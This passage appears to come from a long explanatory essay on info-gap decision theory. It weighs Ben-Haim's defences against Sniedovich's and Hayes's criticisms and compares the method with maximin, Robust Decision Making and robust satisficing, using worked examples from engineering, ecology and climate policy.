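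Ben-Haim can also say that other methods depend on similar judgements. Someone who compares A and B over the whole range, for example, has to decide where the range ends. In his account, all robust methods are attempts to balance what people know against what they don't. In a 2007 paper, Jim Hall and Ben-Haim argued that if decision makers know anything, it is the central tendency rather than the limits of variation. When that is true, a method that starts from the centre makes better use of their knowledge than one that needs limits.

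Sniedovich replies that limits are often easy to find. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, a project has a deadline of no more than about 30 time units. Any single task that takes longer makes the project fail, so the analyst needn't consider longer durations. In another, an animal gains energy at an unknown rate, and Sniedovich suggests limits of plus and minus a million joules per minute. The scheduling limit is useful because it follows from the requirement. The energy limit is safe but not much help, since hardly any of the rates it allows matter to the animal's choice. Ben-Haim's reply therefore refutes the claim that info-gap analysis is uniquely arbitrary, but it fails in cases where the limits are better known than the centre.

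His most direct reply is that the analysis measures how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable, so it never assumes the estimate is right. He also denies that an info-gap model is local, because its sets usually grow without limit. This reply is fully convincing if ĥ is large enough to cover every value anyone considers plausible. With an estimate of 50, option B works for every value from 8 to 92, and a critic would have to argue that the truth might be below 8.

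For small values of ĥ, the reply is much weaker because the calculation stops at the first failure, even though the sets may grow without limit. Ben-Haim concedes that changing the nominal estimate usually changes the decision. His analysis measures how much error a chosen option can tolerate, but an analyst has to do additional work to find how far the estimate can move before a different option becomes the most robust.

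Ben-Haim also cites evidence that robust strategies are widespread in animal foraging and financial markets, where rivals should drive out those who bet badly. But animals and traders face similar choices repeatedly, which gives them many chances to correct their estimates. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well robust strategies work for someone making a one-off decision with an untested estimate.

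### Assuming that the truth is probably close

Some users defend the method by adding an assumption about likelihood. Sniedovich quotes a 2009 paper on flood risk by Hall and Harvey, who assume that values become less likely the further they lie from the estimate. He answers that this assumption is too weak, because a very wide bell curve satisfies it and still places most of the probability far from its centre.

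His point applies to options A and B. Suppose the unknown follows a normal distribution centred on the estimate of 10. With a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 2 per cent chance that only A works and a 0.1 per cent chance that only B works, so A, the info-gap choice, is also more likely to work. With a standard deviation of 3, the chances are about 9 and 16 per cent, so B is more likely to work. Both distributions satisfy Hall and Harvey's assumption. The robustness ranking is therefore right when the estimate is good but wrong when it is poor, which is a weakness in a method that people recommend for poor estimates.

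Hayes and three colleagues raised a related concern in a 2013 paper, which Sniedovich quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013). They object that users bring in plausibility ad hoc, although the theory's core premise excludes it. They also say that users should argue why the method would give insight in their particular situation, not just claim that it handles severe uncertainty. This is a reasonable standard that an engineer with a measured load and a known direction of failure can easily meet, unlike someone choosing between A and B on the basis of a guess.

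### Repeating the analysis from other estimates

An analyst can test how much a ranking depends on the estimate by repeating the calculation from other estimates she could defend. For example, in the Sumatran rhino decision, Regan and her colleagues put the probability that demographic accidents were causing the decline at 0.5. The table below shows the calculation repeated for probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, with the probabilities of the other three causes kept in the same proportions to each other.

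| Estimated probability of demographic accidents | Required chance of survival | ĥ, new reserve | ĥ, captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

If the manager requires a 12 per cent chance of survival, captive breeding is about twice as robust as the reserve at all three estimates, so the dispute over the exact probability doesn't affect her choice. If she requires only 7 per cent, the choice depends on which side of 0.5 the estimate falls. Since the utilities in that study were only illustrative, a manager shouldn't let the robustness ranking decide that case.

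Sniedovich doesn't think this remedy can save the method. If four estimates lead to the recommendations "go north", "go south", "go east" and "go west", he asks, where should the decision maker go? She would need one more theory to choose the estimates and another to reconcile the recommendations. He is right that repeating the analysis doesn't choose an option in such a case, but it does show that the recommendation depends on the estimate, which is worth knowing before anyone acts on it. When the recommendations agree, as they do for the 12 per cent requirement, she doesn't need to reconcile them.

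Rout and her colleagues reported that the number of surveys after which managers should declare an invasive species gone depends on the nominal estimate of the probability that it is still present. Hot and his colleagues found that the robustness of their solar panels varied widely with the estimated prestress. Theirs was partly a comparison of designs, since engineers can choose how much prestress to apply, but it shows that an analysis using a single starting value can miss much of this variation.

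The choice of plan can also depend only weakly on the nominal estimate. In the survey model, every survey after the first costs $1,000, so with the $10,000 budget used earlier, ten surveys leave $1,000 for expected damage and an eleventh would leave nothing. Ten surveys remain the most robust plan as long as managers expect each one to cut the probability of presence by more than half. The nominal estimate is that each survey cuts this probability to 13.6 per cent of its previous value, but managers could assume 40 per cent instead and still conduct ten surveys.

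All these estimates, however, assume that every additional survey reduces the probability. If some animals avoid every survey, the estimates are all wrong in the same way, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Rival estimates of AI progress could also share an error if they all rely on the same tests. An analyst who wants to check for a shared error should include at least one estimate that rests on different data or a different model.

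### Reporting where each option fails

An analyst can report every region in which an option fails, rather than only the distance to the first failure. For options A and B, the report would say that A works from 7 to 13 and B works from 8 to 100. This doesn't depend on the nominal estimate or the scaling, and anyone with a view about the true value can use it. With only one or two uncertain quantities, there is little excuse for leaving it out. Sniedovich similarly suggests that an analyst who intends to vary the estimate might as well evaluate the options on a grid covering all the possible values.

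Some researchers have tried to reduce this information to a single number. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, by Sniedovich, describes a study of container inspections that defines the robustness of an inspection rate as the number of possible combinations of three uncertain quantities for which the rate meets the requirement. This measure doesn't depend on a central estimate, but it counts every combination equally, so it has the same problem as Keynes's density example. On the original scale from 1 to 100, the region in which B works is about 15 times as wide as the region in which A works. If the analyst uses the reciprocal of the same quantity, B's region is less than twice as wide. B ranks above A on both scales here, but in other cases the ranking could change with the scale.

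When many quantities are uncertain, nobody can inspect the whole region, and a summary such as the classification trees in the fisheries study can distort its shape. An analyst can instead report the failure closest to the estimate and a few very different failures further away, each in its original units, so that an expert can judge whether any of them is realistic.

### Fixing the estimate early, and making it pessimistic

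An analyst who sees the results before she settles on an estimate may choose the one that gives the answer she wants. Suppose the engineer with data on five machines needs a robustness of at least 0.4, and her beam passes if she uses the median load but fails if she uses the average. She could avoid choosing the median just because it passes by writing down the estimate, its source and what she means by "best" before she runs the calculation. She should do the same for the widths, since they can reverse a ranking just as easily. If she finds better data later, she can publish both results and explain the change.

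Fixing the estimate early makes manipulation harder, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Fixing it early is most useful when whoever chooses the estimate has a stake in the answer, such as a manufacturer setting the margin for its own product.

A deliberately pessimistic estimate hides part of the margin in the estimate, as the padded load figure for the cantilever did. It can still be a cautious choice when only one quantity matters and everyone agrees which direction is bad. An engineer who knows only that the load is more likely to be above her estimate than below it can keep the unpadded estimate and use a one-sided or asymmetric interval.

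For options A and B, the pessimistic direction isn't clear, because a low value is bad for both but a high value is bad only for A. In the rhino decision, raising the probability of demographic accidents is pessimistic for all three plans, but it harms captive breeding much more than the reserve. If a manager required a 7 per cent chance of survival and raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.6 as a precaution, she would be choosing the reserve before comparing the plans.

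## Deciding how much robustness is enough

After choosing a nominal estimate and finding how much error a design tolerates, an analyst still has to decide whether to accept the design. She can't decide from the robustness ĥ alone, because it only measures distance from the estimate, in units she chose. A robustness of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance of success, and unlike a probability, ĥ can exceed 1.

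If a beam tolerates a load 40 per cent above the estimate, its chance of failing depends on how far off such estimates usually are. For illustration, the table assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of the load error | Chance of an excess above 40% | Chance of an excess above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 20% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
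| 40% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 31% | 16% |

A robustness of 0.4 is ample in the first row and poor in the last. Doubling the robustness to 0.8 cuts the risk about 700-fold if the standard deviation is 20 per cent, but only halves it if the standard deviation is 80 per cent. Robustness to a 40 per cent error should therefore reassure only someone who already thinks that larger errors are unlikely.

### The return of plausibility

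Some analysts choose info-gap theory to avoid specifying a probability distribution. Keith Hayes, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, warned in a 2011 report that they may be disappointed, because they still have to say how plausible the possible values are before they can identify a robust strategy. Sniedovich quotes the report in *Second Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion of Info-Gap*.

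An analyst who declares a robustness of 0.4 sufficient has judged that larger errors are implausible, which is the kind of judgement the method was supposed to avoid. Without that judgement, the number gives her no grounds for accepting or rejecting the design.

The dilemma arises when people use ĥ, since they can calculate it without any view about likelihood. To use it, the engineer doesn't need a full distribution, only a judgement that errors above 40 per cent are rare enough to accept. But that judgement is about the tail, where she has the least evidence and where Ben-Haim distrusts fitted distributions. Info-gap analysis identifies which part of the tail matters, but she still has to judge whether errors there are rare enough.

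*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how ecologists had used the method and found that nearly all the applications dealt only with errors in a model's parameters. Ecologists typically ignored errors in the model's structure and dependence between parameters, although these can be just as severe.

Structural errors and dependence between errors both affect how much robustness is enough. A structural error, such as a blind spot shared by every eradication survey, may lie outside the info-gap model, in which case no value of ĥ protects against it. Dependence changes how likely errors are to occur together. Suppose a beam can survive a load 30 per cent above its estimate and a strength 30 per cent below its estimate at the same time. If each error has a 10 per cent chance of being worse than that, and the errors are independent, the chance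 that both are worse is 1 per cent. If one careless contractor supplied both estimates, that chance could be as high as 10 per cent.

Hayes and colleagues advise ecologists and managers to weigh the method's strengths and weaknesses rather than adopt it by default, however they define severe uncertainty. They list four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary scaling of the errors, and the ad hoc use of plausibility. The first three can distort ĥ, while the fourth would remain even if the analyst had calculated ĥ perfectly.

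### When more robustness means a better chance of success

Ben-Haim gives a partial answer in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011). If the more robust option is also the one more likely to succeed, an analyst can pick the likelier option by comparing robustness, without knowing any probabilities. Ben-Haim calls results of this kind proxy theorems because they let robustness stand in for the probability of success.

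In the simplest case, such as the council's choice between its own crew and a contractor, one quantity is uncertain, and harm only rises as it increases. If two beams for the same floor yield at 150 and 130 kN, the stronger one is more robust and also at least as likely to hold, whatever the distribution of loads.

Even here, the theorem only ranks the beams and doesn't establish whether the better one is good enough. The stronger beam is better whether the standard deviation of the load is 15 kN, as assumed earlier, or 50 kN. But with an estimated load of 100 kN, the load exceeds that beam's capacity about one year in 2,300 in the first case and about one year in six in the second.

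A robustness ranking can be wrong when the options depend on different quantities. Suppose an engineer can fix a bracket to a wall with bolts or with glue. The bolts hold unless the load exceeds its estimate by more than 30 per cent. The glue can carry any likely load but softens if the temperature exceeds its estimate by more than 20 per cent. If robustness is measured by fractional error, the bolts score 0.3 and the glue 0.2, so the bolts rank higher.

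Suppose both errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent for the load and 5 per cent for the temperature. The bolts fail when the load is more than one standard deviation above its estimate, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The glue fails only when the temperature error exceeds four standard deviations, about once in 32,000 cases. An engineer who chose by robustness would pick the bolts, even though they are far more likely to fail.

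Comparing the two percentages is doubtful because a percentage error in temperature depends on where the scale puts zero. Suppose the estimated temperature is 50°C and the glue softens above 60°C. Its robustness is 0.2 in Celsius but only 0.03 in kelvins, where the same rise is from 323 to 333.

Ben-Haim states the general condition with a property he calls coherence. Let c(r) be the largest value of the uncertain quantity that option r survives, and let q*(h, r) be the largest value in its info-gap set at horizon h. The clearance of the option is

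c(r) − q*(h, r).

The info-gap model and the true distribution are coherent if the option with the better chance of staying below its failure point also has the larger clearance, both at its own robustness and at the other option's. For one uncertain quantity and an outcome that only worsens as it rises, Ben-Haim proves that robustness and probability rank two options the same way if and only if coherence holds. (The theorem also needs the robustnesses to be positive and finite and the sets to grow without jumps.)

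The theorem's coherence condition comes close to assuming what the theorem is meant to establish, that the two rankings agree. An option's clearance is zero at its own robustness, so having the larger clearance at both horizons amounts to being more robust. The theorem is useful in practice in special cases where an analyst can show coherence without knowing the probabilities. For example, coherence always holds when neither the distribution nor the info-gap sets depend on the decision, as with the two beams.

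The engineer can also make the rankings agree by scaling the errors well. If she gives the load a width of 30 per cent and the temperature a width of 5 per cent, the bolts have a robustness of 1 and the glue 4, which ranks them correctly. The glue ranks first whenever the load's width is more than 1.5 times the temperature's. If the two distributions have the same shape, the glue is also more likely to succeed whenever the load's true spread is more than 1.5 times the temperature's. So she doesn't need the exact standard deviations. She only has to judge correctly whether load errors are typically more than 1.5 times as large as temperature errors, which requires far less information than specifying a distribution but is still a judgement about likelihood.

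Problems with many uncertain quantities need a similar judgement. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, an investor buys several risky assets and only their total payoff matters, which reduces the many unknowns to the one that the theorem requires. But the range of possible totals depends on which assets the investor buys, so the easy case no longer applies. Ben-Haim shows that suitable info-gap models are coherent with the normal distribution and with other distributions that can be standardised in the same way. He also cites work by Lior Davidovitch showing that proxy theorems need very strict conditions.

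Ben-Haim argues that competition selects for coherent models even when nobody knows the distribution, because agents whose models happen to be coherent survive more often. Like his argument from foraging animals, this doesn't help someone making a one-off decision.

### Whether robustness is the right thing to want

Some people think robust satisficing is the right response to severe uncertainty even without a link to probability. Schwartz and colleagues start from the usual advice to someone choosing a college: score each college on every attribute, weight the attributes by importance and add up the weighted scores. But the scores are guesses, the weights may change because the applicant is only seventeen, and she can't reliably predict how she will feel once she is at a college. They suggest she instead ask which college would be satisfactory even if many of these guesses turned out to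 be wrong. Similarly, someone saving for retirement could ask which investment strategy would produce a million dollars under the widest range of conditions.

They warn against inventing probabilities to fill gaps in knowledge. They note that before the financial crisis, sellers passed off many bundles of sub-prime debt as high quality by assuming that defaults were uncorrelated, when nobody knew the correlations. The example is a good argument against false precision, but not for info-gap analysis in particular, since Hayes and his co-authors found that ecologists using info-gap analysis also tended to ignore dependence.

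Schwartz and his co-authors also defend robust satisficing in some cases where probabilities are available. For example, several excellent colleges may be so close in expected quality that nobody can tell which is best, yet differ in how good they would be if things went wrong. Choosing the most robust one then sacrifices little expected quality. This is probably their most persuasive argument, though it mainly supports using robustness to choose between options that are nearly equal in expected quality.

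A critic could try to fit robustness into ordinary utility theory by counting it among the things the decision maker values. Proponents of info-gap reply that confidence in an outcome isn't itself an outcome, and that the enlarged utility function would also rest on uncertain estimates, so the decision maker should test its robustness too. They deny that this leads to an infinite regress, as long as people are willing to judge what they do and don't know. By relying on that judgment, they concede much of what Hayes asked for.

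Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* adds that Schwartz and colleagues take the "good enough" outcome as given. A robustness curve shows a saver how much more error she could tolerate if she aimed for $800,000 instead of $1 million, but the theory gives her no rule for choosing a target.

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine the norm more sympathetically in *Tough enough?*. Their subject is Robust Decision Making, so not all their conclusions carry over to info-gap analysis. They begin with a common intuition. A policy that is best under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude, so it seems wiser to choose a policy that does acceptably under more of them.

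To say that one policy does well under more of the admissible distributions than another, an analyst has to weigh the distributions against each other, which looks like assigning probabilities to them. The difficulty is that an argument from the statistician Leonard Savage then leads back to a single probability. For example, someone who gives equal weight to a 10 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of flooding is committed to a 20 per cent chance.

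Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the weights aren't probabilities if none of the distributions is the correct one, because there is then no fact for them to be probabilities about. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, since researchers in the field often call the true probabilities unknown, which implies that they exist. The reply fails if the analyst counts future states of the world instead of distributions, because exactly one of those states will come true.

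The objection in this form doesn't apply to info-gap analysis, because ĥ is a distance rather than a count. But the analyst's choice of units can affect the result much as a set of weights would. With the bolts and the glue, the ratio between the two widths determined the ranking, and the only good reason to prefer one ratio to another was a belief about which errors were more likely.

They also defend looking for policies that are good enough under many distributions, rather than best under many, with an analogy to voting in which each distribution is a voter. Suppose 60 per cent of the voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If each votes only for its favourite, the combined policy wins. But if the combined policy is split into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, each version may get 30 per cent, and the tax wins with 40.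 If voters instead approve every policy they find good enough, most supporters of one combined version will also approve the other, so the split does no harm.

This works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. Users of Robust Decision Making often define it by regret, meaning how far a policy falls short of the best one available, so adding an option can change which of the others pass. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, particularly for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. An info-gap analysis with a fixed requirement uses such a threshold, so adding a third beam to the comparison leaves the robustness of the first two unchanged.

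They draw no firm conclusions. Voting for every acceptable option may be better than voting for one favourite but worse than some other system. But one of their suggestions is useful for safety margins. They propose that robust satisficing could be a necessary condition for a good choice, and that people could use other criteria to choose among the options that meet it. An engineer would then have to decide how much robustness to require, and could pick the lightest beam that has it instead of seeking the largest ĥ she can get.

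### Setting the required level

An engineer can base the required robustness on past errors, on designs that people already accept, or on the cost of making the design more robust. All three approaches require some judgement about likelihood, but not a full probability distribution.

Past errors are the best guide when someone has recorded them. Suppose the surveyor who estimated the council's contaminated soil has worked on 19 similar plots. The true amount was 45 per cent above her estimate in the worst case and 25 per cent above it in the next worst. If the new plot is like the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new plot has a one-in-20 chance of having it. If the council can accept a risk of about 5 per cent, it can require a robustness of 0.45, which takes a budget of $18,500 under option 2. A budget of $18,000 gives a robustness of only 0.4, which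 one of the 19 earlier errors would have exceeded.

This reasoning uses only the order of the errors, so the council doesn't have to guess the shape of the tail, but it needs a lot of data. To bring the risk down to 1 per cent, the surveyor would need 99 earlier plots. When several quantities are uncertain, the analyst can convert each past case into the smallest h that would have covered it. If the soil was 30 per cent above its estimate and the contractor's fee 10 per cent above, and both have the same fractional width, the smallest h that covers that case is 0.3.

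The method assumes that the new case resembles the old ones and that the record is complete. The surveyor's record overstates her errors if she checked the true amount only when a job ran over budget, and understates them if she left out her worst jobs. The assumption of resemblance matters most for new technology, where the analyst may have to decide which earlier estimates count as similar before she has any evidence that they are.

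When nobody has recorded the errors, an engineer can calculate the robustness of designs that people already accept and require a new design to match it. If satellite solar panels built with the customary factor of 1.2 have survived their launches, the designer of a similar panel could require the robustness of 0.17 that this factor provides, and would need a particular reason to insist on the 0.3 that Hot and colleagues used as an illustration. She must use the same info-gap model for both designs, so that their robustness is measured on the same scale and the units of h matter much less.

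This comparison assumes that the accepted designs are adequate, that the new estimate is at least as reliable as the old ones, and that a failure would be no worse. A clean record is weaker evidence of adequacy than it seems, because even if one design in 20 were bound to fail, 30 in a row would survive about 21 per cent of the time. The accepted designs may also be much stronger than they need to be, since engineers learn little from parts that never fail about how much material they could save.

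She can also look at how much more work or material each further increase in robustness takes. Sometimes this amount rises so steeply that it suggests a place to stop. For the managers surveying for a surviving pest, raising the robustness from 0.25 to 0.5 took seven more surveys, and going from 0.5 to 0.75 would take another 18. Other designs, such as the tapered cantilever, have no such point. Thickening all its sections in proportion takes about 7 kilograms of steel for the first 0.5 of robustness, 6 for the next 0.5 and 5 for the one after.

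The engineer can calculate a break-even probability to decide whether more robustness is worth buying. Suppose the steel that raises the cantilever's robustness from 0.5 to 1.0 costs $60, and a failure would cost $60,000. The extra steel makes a difference only if the load is between 50 and 100 per cent above its estimate, because both beams survive a smaller excess and both fail under a larger one. The steel is therefore worth buying if the chance of a load in that range is more than one in 1,000. She only has to judge whether she is confident that the chance is lower than this, without estimating the chance itself.

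This assumes that she can put a price on failure and that the price is the same whichever load causes it. It also gives less guidance as the stakes rise. If a failure would cost $60 million, the break-even probability is one in a million, and no realistic record of past loads could show that the actual probability is lower. She would keep adding steel until some error outside the info-gap model, such as a badly made anchor in the wall, became the greater danger. After that, she would do better to spend the money checking the anchor.

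## Checking the choice against other robust decision methods

An engineer who has chosen a beam by its robustness can check the choice by applying a different decision method to the same problem. If the answers agree, her choice doesn't depend on features specific to info-gap analysis, although it may still depend on a system model that both methods share. If they disagree, she can often trace the difference to one judgement, such as an assumed limit on the load, and decide whether she believes it.

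### Info-gap robustness as a maximin problem

Sniedovich maintains that info-gap analysis is maximin under another name, and he released a proof at the end of 2006. The idea is to treat the decision as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst value available. The decision maker chooses an option q and also claims a horizon of uncertainty, h. The opponent then picks any value u from the set U(h, ũ). If the loss stays within the limit K, she scores h, and otherwise she scores nothing. In symbols,

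ĥ(q, K) = max over h ≥ 0 of [ min over u in U(h, ũ) of φ(h, u) ],

where φ(h, u) equals h if L(q, u) ≤ K, and 0 otherwise.

If her claim h is no larger than the robustness ĥ, no value in the set breaks the limit, so the opponent can't stop her scoring h. If she claims more, the opponent can pick a value that breaks the limit, and she scores zero. The best score she can guarantee is therefore ĥ.

Suppose the council clearing its building plot has a budget of $22,000 and claims a horizon of 0.7, which lets the opponent choose up to 17 truckloads. Under option 1 (its own crew and a haulier), 17 loads cost $24,000, so the council scores nothing. Under option 2 (the contractor), 17 loads cost $21,000, so it scores 0.7. The largest horizon the council can claim and still be sure of staying within budget is 0.6 under option 1 and 0.8 under option 2, the same robustness values as before.

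Ben-Haim replies that the two methods require different inputs from the user. Ben-Haim, Dacso and Zetola (2012), in *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence*, call info-gap analysis "operationally distinct" from min-max, the form of maximin that applies to losses. A min-max user has to know the worst case, whereas an info-gap user has to name an acceptable outcome. In a 2010 book that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Ben-Haim writes that the two strategies "will sometime agree and sometime differ".

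Min-max and info-gap can lead the council to different options. To use ordinary min-max, the council has to state how wrong the surveyor could be. If it says 20 per cent, the worst costs are $14,000 for option 1 and $16,000 for option 2, so it picks option 1. If it uses info-gap with a budget of $22,000, it picks option 2. The robustness curves cross at an error of 40 per cent, so the two methods would agree if the council assumed a larger error than that.

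Ben-Haim's distinction is less clear in his own example. His tuberculosis study examines which public health measures would keep the number of cases below a chosen level after ten years, when relapse and infection rates are uncertain. The researchers used published ranges to scale the errors in many of these rates. One slow relapse rate has an estimate of 0.001 a year and a range of 0.0005 to 0.0015. They gave it a width of 0.0005, so h = 1 reproduces the range. They could have run a min-max analysis over such ranges. Info-gap analysis also lets them go beyond the ranges, which is valuable if the ranges are too narrow.

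The proof settles the mathematical question, and according to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim has at times accepted it as correct. Info-gap users can therefore use solution methods developed for maximin, and they can't claim to avoid worst-case analysis, since they do one at every horizon. The council still doesn't need to know the largest possible amount of soil, because the score in the proof is the size of the tolerated error, not the council's costs. The algebra is the same whether the nominal estimate is a careful measurement or a wild guess, so Sniedovich needs his separate argument about the radius of stability to show that the method is unsuitable for severe uncertainty.

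### How many animals to test at the border

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, worked out exactly when the two approaches agree. In their example, an official must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. Letting an infected herd through costs 10 million units, and destroying a herd after a positive test costs 100,000. The test detects 99.99 per cent of diseased animals and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of healthy ones. Testing m animals costs 1,000(m − 1)², so the tenth test adds 17,000, and testing the whole herd would cost 62 million, about six times as much as letting an infected herd through.

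The main unknown is the probability r that an animal is infected. Troffaes and Gosling assume that one animal's infection doesn't affect another's. They describe this as the worst case, because a disease that had spread through the whole herd would show up in a single test.

In their info-gap analysis, r can lie anywhere from 0 to a horizon h, and the best number of tests is the one that keeps the expected loss within a limit for the largest h. They compare this with methods that use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. At each horizon, the set contains every distribution that confines r to the range from 0 to h. Γ-minimax picks the option whose highest expected loss across the set is lowest. The same rule for gains is called Γ-maximin. Maximality is less demanding, because it rejects an option only if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution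 in the set, and keeps the rest.

| Limit on expected loss (million) | Tests chosen by info-gap | Infection probability tolerated | Maximal choices at that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.021% | 1 to 2 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.043% | 1 to 4 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.091% | 1 to 6 |
| 3.0 | 10 | 0.148% | 1 to 10 |
| 4.0 | 13 | 0.216% | 1 to 13 |

Troffaes and Gosling prove that every info-gap choice is also maximal. Info-gap and Γ-minimax recommend the same option if the info-gap user sets her limit at the lowest worst-case loss that any option can achieve at a given horizon, and if that lowest loss increases beyond that horizon. Since Γ-minimax choices are always maximal, info-gap choices are too. The council's two methods disagreed because its limit of $22,000 did not match the lowest worst-case loss at an assumed error of 20 per cent.

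When the conditions fail, either method can give a poor answer. If the worst-case losses of two plans jump from below the limit to above it at the same horizon, info-gap analysis ranks the plans equally, even if one has a lower worst-case loss at every horizon. If one plan loses nothing for errors up to 1 and another loses nothing for errors up to 2, Γ-minimax ranks them equally at a horizon of 1, but info-gap analysis with a limit of zero picks the second. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would agree with Γ-minimax in the first case and with info-gap in the second.

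Being maximal is weak support for a choice, though. With a limit of 3 million, any number of tests from one to ten is maximal, so the check rules out eleven or more but gives no reason to prefer ten tests over one.

The number of tests also matters much less than the table suggests. By the paper's formulas, one test keeps the expected loss below 3 million up to an infection probability of about 0.144 per cent, and ten tests raise that limit only to 0.148 per cent. At the higher figure, the herd has a 31 per cent chance of containing a diseased animal, and ten tests reduce the chance of letting an infected herd through only to about 29 per cent. An official who saw three methods agree on ten tests might feel well protected, but she would still need a cheaper test or some other safeguard.

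### Mapping failures with Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM), the RAND method that Mogensen and Thorstad examined, needs no nominal estimate. The people involved first agree on their goals, the available actions and the uncertain factors. Analysts then simulate each action under hundreds or thousands of combinations of values for those factors and record where it meets the goals. In scenario discovery, an algorithm searches for a short description of the runs that failed. A water company might learn that its plan fails mainly when demand grows quickly and a new reservoir opens late. It can then change the plan, perhaps by watching for early signs of a delay and preparing a response, and rerun the simulations.

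The classification trees in the English Channel fisheries study served a similar purpose. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) groups RDM with info-gap analysis because analysts use both to look for vulnerable scenarios before assigning likelihoods.

An RDM analyst still has to choose the range of values to simulate, and that choice can affect the result as much as a nominal estimate would. In the earlier example, option A works from 7 to 13 and option B from 8 to 100. If she simulated only values from 6 to 12, A would succeed in five-sixths of the range and B in two-thirds. She can reduce the problem by reporting the conditions under which each option fails instead of the share of successful runs.

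### Direct comparisons on climate and water

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) applied RDM and info-gap analysis to the same decision about greenhouse gas emissions. Both methods had advocates on the team, since Lempert had helped develop RDM and Hall had written about info-gap analysis with Ben-Haim. The team compared four strategies under 2,662 combinations of uncertain values, according to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, where Sniedovich examines a preprint of the study. They used a model from *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, in which McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) modified DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. In their version, a major ocean circulation in the North Atlantic can collapse, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide passes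 an unknown threshold.

Hall and his colleagues found that the methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They attributed the differences to the order of the steps, the treatment of gains and losses, and the use of imprecise information about probabilities. Info-gap analysis, for instance, assesses losses and gains separately, using robustness for losses and opportuneness for gains. RDM studies often use regret, which is how far a strategy falls short of the best one available, so a missed gain counts against a strategy just as a loss does.

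They also say in their preprint that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarise trade-offs to inform a decision maker's judgement. Sniedovich calls this a distortion and quotes Ben-Haim's instruction to choose the most robust policy. Sniedovich is right for any single requirement, because the option with the largest ĥ ranks first. But the order can change with the requirement, as it did for the council at $18,000, and a climate planner has no obvious equivalent of a fixed budget. Someone setting a safety margin usually has to commit to one requirement, so the strict ranking applies.

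Sniedovich's criticism of the calculation is stronger. Four strategies and 2,662 combinations give only 10,648 outcomes, so the team could have reported how each strategy performed in all of them. With so few cases, they had little reason to stop at the first failure near an estimate. He also complains that the preprint omits the function used to calculate the outcomes, so nobody can check the results.

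The partial agreement between the methods is evidence about decision rules but not about the climate, because both used the same model. If the model misrepresents the economic damage, both assessments of the policies will be wrong, perhaps in the same way. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) suggests that switching the decision rule from maximising the expected outcome to avoiding regret favours more aggressive emissions cuts. The paper's explanation is that doing too little could turn out much worse than doing too much, given the uncertainty about economic growth and climate damage.

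*Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* compared the two methods in a case study that used climate projections. The info-gap analysis measured robustness locally and tested strategies that the researchers had chosen beforehand. The robust optimisation measured robustness globally and used an algorithm to both generate and evaluate strategies. In an earlier version of the comparison, the choice of method and its settings affected which strategies ranked highest.

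This design makes a disagreement hard to interpret. If robust optimisation finds a cheaper plan, the cause may be its measure of robustness or the larger number of plans it searched. An analyst can separate the two by calculating the info-gap robustness of the plans that the algorithm generates. Similarly, an engineer comparing decision methods should apply them all to the same list of beams.

### Limiting how fast the shortfall grows

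Info-gap analysis finds where an option first misses its requirement but ignores how badly it misses after that. Long, Sim and Zhou developed a form of optimisation, also called robust satisficing, that takes the size of the miss into account. The user supplies a target τ, which must be achievable if the nominal model is right. In its simplest form, the method looks for the option with the smallest number κ such that

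loss − τ ≤ κ × (distance from the nominal estimate)

for every possible value of the uncertain quantity. The option may miss the target when the estimate is wrong, but the shortfall can't exceed κ for each unit of error. A small κ means the option deteriorates slowly. Long, Sim and Zhou apply the rule to average losses and measure the distance between two probability distributions, roughly by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

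Suppose the council has a budget of $16,000 and knows that the plot can't contain more than 20 loads. Option 1 is more robust, since it stays within budget up to 13 loads and option 2 only up to 12. But with 20 loads, option 1 exceeds the budget by $14,000 and option 2 by $8,000. Since 20 loads is ten more than the surveyor estimated, dividing these amounts by ten gives a κ of $1,400 per load for option 1 and $800 for option 2. The council would therefore choose option 2 under the newer method.

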